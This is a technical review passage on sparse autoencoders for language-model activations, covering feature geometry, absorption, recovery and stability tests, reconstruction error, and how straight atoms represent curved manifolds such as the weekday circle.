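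A patchwork of this kind could be more accurate if each region had its own axes, and Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate one runs a separate PCA in each region. But the third number in the code would then mean something different in each region, so nobody could interpret it as one feature. An SAE's atoms keep the same directions in every region, which makes its error larger.

The span of all the atoms, by contrast, is not very informative. Any two of the three atoms above span the plane, and tens of thousands of atoms will normally span all 4,096 dimensions of a Llama activation. Reconstructions are restricted because only a few features are active at once. One of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained has 32,768 features and keeps 64 per token, so each reconstruction lies in a cone of at most 64 dimensions. There are about $10^{200}$ ways to choose 64 features from 32,768,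 and the 500 million training tokens can have used at most 500 million of them. Most of what the SAE has learned about the data is which small sets of features fire together.

### What each architecture assumes about shape

The rule that decides when a feature fires also limits the shape of the concepts it can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumption behind several designs, including SpaDE, which the paper introduces. A SpaDE feature fires when the activation is close to a learned point, instead of when a dot product is large.

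| Architecture | Where a feature fires | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
| TopK | in a group of pyramid-shaped regions | concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a learned point | concepts are some distance apart |

One experiment tested the flat-boundary assumption on artificial clusters in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could easily separate clusters far from the origin from the others, but not those near the origin. For each SAE, the experiment measured the F1 score of the feature that best matched a cluster. F1 combines the share of the feature's firings that are on points in the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that make the feature fire. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored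 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. SpaDE features scored 1 on both.

A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

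These results favour SpaDE for curved or compact concepts, but Hindupur and colleagues mainly studied concepts that exclude one another, and language models usually represent several concepts at once. SpaDE's feature strengths sum to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms and lies inside a bounded shape with flat faces, whereas reconstructions from other SAEs lie in an unbounded cone. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, when concepts add together, atoms used as points in this way can only represent whole combinations of concepts. Representing seven weekdays in ten languages would take about 70 such atoms, while a dictionary of directions could use seven atoms for the days and ten for the languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, their SpaDE SAE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84–96% for the SAEs with ordinary directions.

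### Structure among the atoms at three scales

Two features can be close in three senses: their atoms can point in similar directions (measured by cosine similarity), they can fire on the same inputs (co-activation), or they can change the model's output in similar ways. Features that are close in one sense need not be close in another. For example, features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might have similar atoms but almost never fire on the same token. This makes feature maps easy to misread. The map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler places features by the similarity of their written descriptions, so neighbours on it may have quite different atoms.

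*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of where atoms lie, examines SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at three scales.

At small scale, "The Geometry of Concepts" looks for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. The researchers computed the differences between all pairs of features, grouped similar differences and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations at an early layer, where word length was the main source of variation. The length of the word "Switzerland", for example, distorted the shape. The parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate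 labelled groups.

This evidence for structure among SAE atoms is weaker than it seems. The clear examples come from activations rather than atoms. The method also uses the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so some improvement was to be expected.

**Middle scale.** Here they compared atom positions with co-activation. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features of a layer-12 SAE fired in each block of 256 tokens. For two features, let $n_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both fire, $n_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. The phi coefficient is

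$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} .$$

When two features each fire in 20 of 100 blocks, $\phi$ is 0.75 if they share 16 of those blocks and 0 if they share four, the number expected by chance.

Grouping the features by $\phi$ alone, without using their atoms, produced one group for code and mathematics and another for English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The atoms in each group also tended to lie near one another. The agreement between these groups and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's group from its atom beat the same classifier on random atoms by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out chance, but they don't measure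 how closely the two kinds of grouping agree, and random placement is a weak baseline.

At large scale, the variance of the atoms fell off as a power law over the first 100 principal components, whereas atoms pointing evenly in all directions would vary about equally along every component. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24, so the hundredth component has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12 and about a third at the other two layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but they did not test this explanation.

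### Whether superposition explains the positions

In the simplest account of superposition, each concept's direction only needs to overlap as little as possible with the others. Apollo Research's 2024 essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this account leaves out something important. Suppose an SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly and every feature had an accurate description. Someone could then build a copy of the activation space in which the same features fire on the same inputs, but the atoms point in random, nearly perpendicular directions. If the superposition account were complete, the copy would be as good as the original.

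The essay claims that the copy would lose information. Its main evidence is that the weekdays lie in order on a circle, which superposition gives no reason to expect. It also cites two-dimensional maps of dictionaries, which show related features in rich arrangements, and feature splitting, which suggests that an atom's position depends on its meaning. Apollo Research leaves open whether another theory should supplement superposition or replace it.

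Correlations between concepts offer a less radical explanation. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$ and a value $f_i$ for its presence. Before any filtering, and leaving out a constant, its reconstruction is

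$$\hat{f}_i = \lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The sum is the interference from other words. In the simplest account, this interference is noise, so the directions should spread apart. But when words occur together in regular enough patterns, the interference can help, as when "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". For a linear autoencoder whose data vary along no more directions than it has dimensions, the best solution makes the sum equal to $(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2) f_i$, which is exactly what the first term leaves out.

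The trained autoencoder, which also had a ReLU, clustered related words and arranged the twelve months in order round a circle. PCA on the month words alone produced the same circle, so it was already present in the data. The clusters were clearest when the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions. They weakened at 800 but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training often does. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts overlap because they are related.

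The weekday circle is therefore weaker evidence for a new theory than the essay assumed, though it did consider that correlations might determine the positions. Its remaining argument is that a list of features and firing patterns is an incomplete description, because the positions need an explanation too. Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up imperfectly with the signal when words occur together in different patterns than in training. An arrangement that reflects training correlations and helps on familiar combinations can therefore add error on new ones.

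### Effects on the output

Comparing two features by their effects on the output makes sense only if each has a typical effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether single features do. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after block 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For a feature $j$ and a text $c$ on which it fires, they computed

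$$\Delta_j(c) = F_c(\hat{x} - z_j d_j) - F_c(\hat{x}),$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's atom, $z_j$ is its strength and $F_c$ is the rest of the model, up to the logits (the raw scores that become next-token probabilities). Both terms start from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the SAE's own error doesn't enter the comparison. They repeated this on up to 64 texts per feature and measured whether the changes in the logits pointed the same way.

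Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, because the feature's atom is fixed. But the later blocks are nonlinear and combine this change with information from the rest of the text, so the logits can change in a different direction for each text.

Hoang and colleagues compared two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry a fact, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features are active throughout a task whose answer depends on the prompt, such as translating a word or copying one that appeared earlier.

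| Features | Number examined | Effects within a few dimensions | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 424 (36.3%) | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 530 (30.3%) | 6 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 |

The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task in which it appears. Of the 239, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. A feature that helps copy words has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a fixed direction would be surprising.

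The pointer-like features still affect the model's performance. On a task in which the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. So a feature can be important even if it has no output direction that a researcher could use for steering. The experiments cover one layer of one small model, and many features could not be clearly classified, so the exact proportions may not generalise. But a consistent direction was rare in all three SAEs and for both kinds of feature.

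### Splitting, absorption and silent features

Different dictionaries can also represent the same concept with different atoms, as when a general feature splits into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, which has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This kind of split does little harm, since a researcher who finds both features can treat them as a pair.

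Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 3, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that do, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to various spellings of "short", fires on that token instead. Its atom contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the atom of feature 6510, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount of that direction.

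Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this contribution. When they prompted the model for the first letter of "short", removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature's atom.

The sparsity penalty rewards replacing two active features with one combined feature. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), so the token "short" produces the activation (1, 1). With one atom for each concept, the code needs two active features, and their strengths sum to 2. With an atom at (0.71, 0.71), a single feature of strength 1.41 gives the same reconstruction. The second code has fewer active features and a lower total strength, but it requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off. Geometrically, a point that was inside the cone spanned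 by two atoms now lies on the ray of a single atom.

In a toy version with four known concepts, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it.

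A silent feature is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent. Another feature may have absorbed it, as with "short". The concept may also be too weak to pass the threshold. In the worked example, the activation (3, 1) has a component of 1 along atom 2, but the bias cancels it exactly. In a TopK SAE, a feature can have a positive value and still be set to zero because $k$ others are larger. Or the dictionary may have no atom for the concept, so the concept remains in the reconstruction error. A linear probe on the activation avoids these particular failures, and none of the Gemma Scope SAEs performed as well as a linear probe on the first-letter task.

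## Tests of whether the features belong to the model

An SAE produces a dictionary from any set of vectors, whether or not a language model uses the dictionary's directions. Splitting and absorption show that the sparsity rule affects which features appear. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore separate four claims about a dictionary: that it recovers the structure behind the activations, that people can interpret its features, that the model uses them, and that they help with some task. A high score for interpretability or usefulness does not show that the dictionary recovers that structure or that the model uses its features.

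### Recovering known directions

Artificial data allow a direct test of recovery, because the researcher chooses the directions that the SAE ought to find. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each vector as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a true direction, $b_i$ is 1 if it is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 directions were active in each vector. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity were right from the start.

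When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues then used more realistic frequencies, with the rarest direction appearing in about three in a million vectors and the most common in about six in a hundred. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

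An SAE can explain this much with the wrong atoms because 3,200 atoms cover a 100-dimensional space densely. Twenty fixed random directions would span a fifth of the dimensions and explain at most about a fifth of the variance. An SAE can use a different 20 atoms for each vector, so it explains much more even if no atom is right. Rare directions are the easiest to miss, since missing one that is active three times in a million adds almost nothing to the average error.

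TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to identify the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained. These artificial data leave out correlations between concepts, but the ranking was the same on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated directions. The average similarity there between a true direction and its closest atom was 0.64 for TopK with $k$ = 20 and 0.31–0.44 for the other three. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models, because on real activations TopK SAEs with some weights fixed at random values remained competitive with the fully trained version.

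### Atoms that match a concept but never fire

An atom may point in a concept's direction even if its feature never fires on that concept. Bal tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), using a toy network that compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each concept to the atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity and counted a value of at least 0.90 as recovery. Bal then presented each concept alone 500 times, set the matched feature to zero and measured the effect on the network's output.

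In a well-trained TopK SAE, all 22 concepts passed the 0.90 similarity threshold, but two of the matched features never fired. In a poorly trained one, 18 concepts passed, and three of the matched features never fired. Setting those five features to zero had no effect, although their atoms matched the concepts with similarities of 0.986 to 0.9998. The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate, up to 77% of recovered features. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched features never fired, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the threshold.

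All five failures occurred because the toy network had stored some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the matching rule ignored the sign. Suppose two concepts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE has one atom at (1, 0). The atom's cosine similarity is 1 with the first concept and −1 with the second, so both count as matches if the sign is ignored. But the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the feature never fires on the second concept. A matching rule that kept the sign, as Korznikov and colleagues' formula does, would not have counted any of the five as recovered. The result is therefore mainly a warning about ignoring the sign when scoring matches.

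The same atoms worked well for steering. Moving an activation in the atom's negative direction strongly raised the output for the concept on which the feature never fired, even though the SAE's own code cannot contain negative strengths. An intervention can therefore succeed without showing what a feature detects or what the model normally does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit along a direction that combined two components. One tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

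Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 hand-written concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that expressed it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate for real models.

### SAEs with random parts

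Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by benchmark scores. To find out how much these scores depend on learning, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some weights fixed at or near random values. The frozen decoder keeps its random atoms, and the frozen encoder keeps its random encoder rows but learns its thresholds and atoms. The soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

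The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The random atoms in the frozen decoder have the same covariance as real activations.

| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
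| | frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| | frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, the one that best separates examples of a concept from other texts. Chance accuracy is 0.50. In the editing test, the researchers replace some of the feature strengths for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

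In the paper's headline comparison, partly random SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. No single partly random version achieves all three scores. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing. The fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

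The editing scores for Llama are weak evidence either way. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail on the intended fact and succeed on all the others. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, so the fully trained SAE's 0.53 is barely better than doing nothing. The same is true at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, which leaves layer 12 as the only informative case.

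The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name implies. Each atom must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it can still learn a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary direction has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any atom, but this does not rule out learning a similarity of 0.6. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the learnable similarity from 0.6 to 0.31, the scores fell to 0.69 for explained variance, 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

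The experiment does undermine the metrics. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which helps explain why a frozen decoder does nearly as well on probing. An interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a frozen decoder have a fully trained encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

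Two dictionaries can get the same score with different features, so equal scores don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the frozen versions alongside it and report the difference on each metric.

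### Models with random weights

Another control trains the SAE as usual but removes what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. One version kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. They also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

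For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features. In the larger models, the descriptions scored similarly for trained and random weights, while those for the control with inconsistent token vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

The features in the random and trained models were different. In a random copy of the largest model, a feature at layer 12 fired on the word "small" and one at layer 24 on "tasks". In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 fired on several words in phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. A detector for a single word is easy to describe accurately, so it can score as well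 as a feature for an abstract concept.

A random network can have such features because it preserves structure from its input. If the token vectors are sparse sums $x = Dz$, multiplying them by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse code with different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random nonlinear layers make activations look sparser. They do not determine which effect explains the transformer results, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

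### Dictionaries from different seeds

If a dictionary described only the model, retraining the SAE from a different random start should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one so as to maximise their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and its atom both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

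Only 30% of features were shared between runs for SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs on an MLP in Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest match had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and that no single run yields all the features a model uses.

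Results from the residual stream are less pessimistic. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. This matching rule compares only atoms, so it is easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's.

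Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the feature descriptions could still score highly. Stability across seeds therefore showed a difference between the trained and random models that description scores could miss.

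Some of the instability comes from how the SAE is trained. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of an L1 SAE's features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Training the TopK SAE on 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of its features unstable. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each encoder row to its atom by requiring their dot product to equal 1, which improved agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

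Agreement between runs is also misleading if the runs share an initialisation. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examined a design that seemed unusually stable and found that both runs started from identical dictionaries, computed by clustering the data. With random starts, the design's dictionaries converged at about half the rate of ordinary TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may inflate the similarity between dictionaries for neighbouring layers. Even features that recur from independent starts need further tests, because recurrence does not show that a description of them is right.

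### Whether different dictionaries can be equally valid

Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect instability if concepts lie on manifolds, because several sets of atoms can represent the same manifold. They write that different initialisations may yield "different but equally valid decompositions".

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same circle perfectly with different atoms. Suppose the circle is centred on the origin and one SAE places three atoms in its plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A sum of two neighbouring atoms with non-negative strengths can reach any point on the circle. A second SAE with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same. The closest atoms in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none of them as shared.

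This explanation fails when the dictionaries have more atoms. With four or more evenly spaced atoms in each dictionary, every atom is within 45 degrees of an atom in the other dictionary, which gives a similarity of at least 0.71. Shifted tilings, in which separate atoms cover separate stretches of the manifold, would therefore cause few mismatches on a flat circle. They could cause more on manifolds that span more dimensions.

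Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence for the general idea. They found that the unstable atoms from one run lay largely in the same subspace as those from other runs, even though the individual atoms did not match. They then showed that sharing a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

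But the subspace in GPT-2 is not small. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the number of dimensions in the activation, compared with 80% for the stable atoms. A circle of weekdays spans only two dimensions. The experiment pooled all the unstable features and did not connect any of them to a particular manifold. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

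A more convincing test would be to train many SAEs from different random initialisations and compare how they represent a manifold that researchers have already found in the activations, such as the one for weekdays. The weekday features in each SAE should together span the same plane and reconstruct the days about equally well. Changing their strengths to move an activation from one day to another should also have the same effect on the model's output. If one SAE reconstructed the days much worse than another, or if changing its features had different effects, the two would not be equally valid.

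Korznikov and colleagues point out that if only groups of features are meaningful, the apparent meaning of a single feature may be a product of the evaluation. That would be a problem because researchers usually describe and steer with one feature at a time. Korznikov and colleagues partly tested groups by giving the probe five features instead of one. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.85 and the best frozen version 0.80, a wider gap than with one feature. But the five features were those that best predicted each concept, so the test did not examine whether they covered a manifold together.

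### What the dictionary leaves out

The features also omit some of what the model represents. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary could not express. Researchers sometimes call it dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) follows up on Gao and colleagues' scaling results by investigating what this error consists of.

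They fitted a linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation. Errors from missing atoms tend to be linearly predictable, and errors from the encoder's thresholds less so. For example, suppose a model uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two concepts, and the SAE has an atom only for the first but otherwise works perfectly. The activation (3, 1) then leaves the error (0, 1), and (2, 4) leaves (0, 4). The error is always the activation's second component, so a linear regression predicts it exactly. Now suppose the SAE has both atoms but sets the second feature to zero whenever its strength is below 2. The error is then (0, 1) for the first activation and zero for the second, a pattern that no linear function of the activation can reproduce in general.

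Engels and colleagues applied the regression to published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on held-out activations. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. A second regression predicted 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. The activation therefore contains a good deal of information about how badly the SAE will reconstruct it.

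The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries add missing concepts. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant relative to the variance of the activations when L0 was fixed. Larger SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the trend continues, widening the dictionary will not remove the nonlinear error.

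The nonlinear part of the error does not seem to consist of concepts that the SAE simply lacks atoms for. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately, the SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well and found less interpretable features than the SAE for the linear part. Searching for a better code for each activation reduced the nonlinear error very slightly, so the encoder's approximations explain only a little of it. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. This interpretation of the nonlinear error remains a hypothesis, because a linear regression cannot identify which concepts are missing.

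Both parts matter to the model. When the researchers inserted them separately, each increased the next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. Information that the dictionary lacks can therefore affect the model's behaviour, and probes trained on reconstructions can test whether a particular concept is among it. It also complicates experiments that edit features, because replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction removes the error as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back. If the edit changes the code from $z$ to $z'$, the new activation is

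$$x' = x + D(z' - z).$$

Any change in the output then comes from the edit alone, though the model might never produce the edited activation on real text.

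## How straight features represent a curved manifold

An SAE can reconstruct a curve accurately by capture, tiling or a mixture of the two. The error may be equally low in all three cases, but a single feature means something different in each.

### Two kinds of dimension

Bhalla and colleagues call their model of activations the additive mixture of manifolds and write it as

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

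where $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on a token, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ turns that position into a vector. A sentence about a cold Tuesday might contribute one point on a temperature curve and one on the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues' finding that a change of context shifts all seven weekdays alike is what an additive model predicts.

Two numbers describe each manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. The embedding dimension, $k$, is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2. For a helix the numbers are 1 and 3, and for a sphere they are 2 and 3. An SAE adds up straight atoms, so $k$ determines how many atoms it needs as axes.

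### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed group $G$ of at most $k$ atoms such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold},$$

where $d_i$ is an atom and $z_i(x)$ is the strength the encoder gives it. The strengths change from point to point but the group does not.

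In tiling, each atom fires on its own patch of the manifold, and the patches barely overlap. Moving along the manifold switches one atom off and the next one on, so a longer curve needs more atoms even if $k$ stays the same. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering, as does *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), and they also use "tiling" more loosely to include dilution.

In dilution, several atoms fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is much larger than $k$, often about ten times as large, because several atoms cover each region. On a circle, the three arrangements might look like this:

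| Arrangement | Atoms used for the circle | Active at a typical point | Share of the circle on which each atom fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, with non-negative strengths | 4 | 2 | a half |
| Tiling | 24 | 1 | 1/24 |
| Dilution | 24 | 6 | a quarter |

Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real problem for interpretability. Dilution preserves the manifold's shape, but neither a short list of axes nor a list of separate patches describes how it does so. They distinguish the arrangements by the number of atoms in the group and by whether those atoms tend to fire together or separately.

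### The circle in numbers

Four atoms at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on the unit circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. For example, the point at 120 degrees is about (−0.5, 0.87), which is 0.5 times the second atom plus 0.87 times the third. In general, the sign of each nonzero coordinate determines which atom is active, and the coordinate's absolute value is the coefficient.

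SAE strengths cannot be negative, so the atoms $e_1$ and $e_2$ reach only the quarter of the circle between them. If strengths could be negative, these two atoms would be enough for the whole circle. Covering all directions in a $k$-dimensional space with non-negative strengths takes at least $k + 1$ atoms, or $2k$ if each axis gets an opposite pair. The strict definition allows only two atoms, so by that definition no SAE of this kind captures a circle centred on the origin. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to non-negative codes, which confine a group of atoms to a cone when the manifold may need the whole flat space.

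A circle centred away from the origin is easier to represent. Three perpendicular atoms can reconstruct all of it with non-negative strengths if its centre lies on the line equally far from all three atoms and its radius is at most 0.71 times the centre's distance from the origin. This still takes one more atom than the circle's plane has dimensions, but no two atoms point in opposite directions. An SAE subtracts only one constant vector, which cannot centre every manifold at once, so off-centre circles may be common.

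Now suppose that only one atom may be active. With $n$ evenly spaced atoms, a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom has a best strength of $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Averaging over angles from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

The table compares this error with the cost of an exact reconstruction from the two nearest atoms.

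| Atoms | Mean squared error with one active | Average sum of strengths for an exact reconstruction with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Four atoms can reconstruct the circle perfectly, but adding more can still lower an SAE's loss. Extra atoms reduce the reconstruction error when only one atom can be active per point, and they reduce an L1 penalty even when the error is already zero. Both kinds of sparsity therefore favour tiling over capture.

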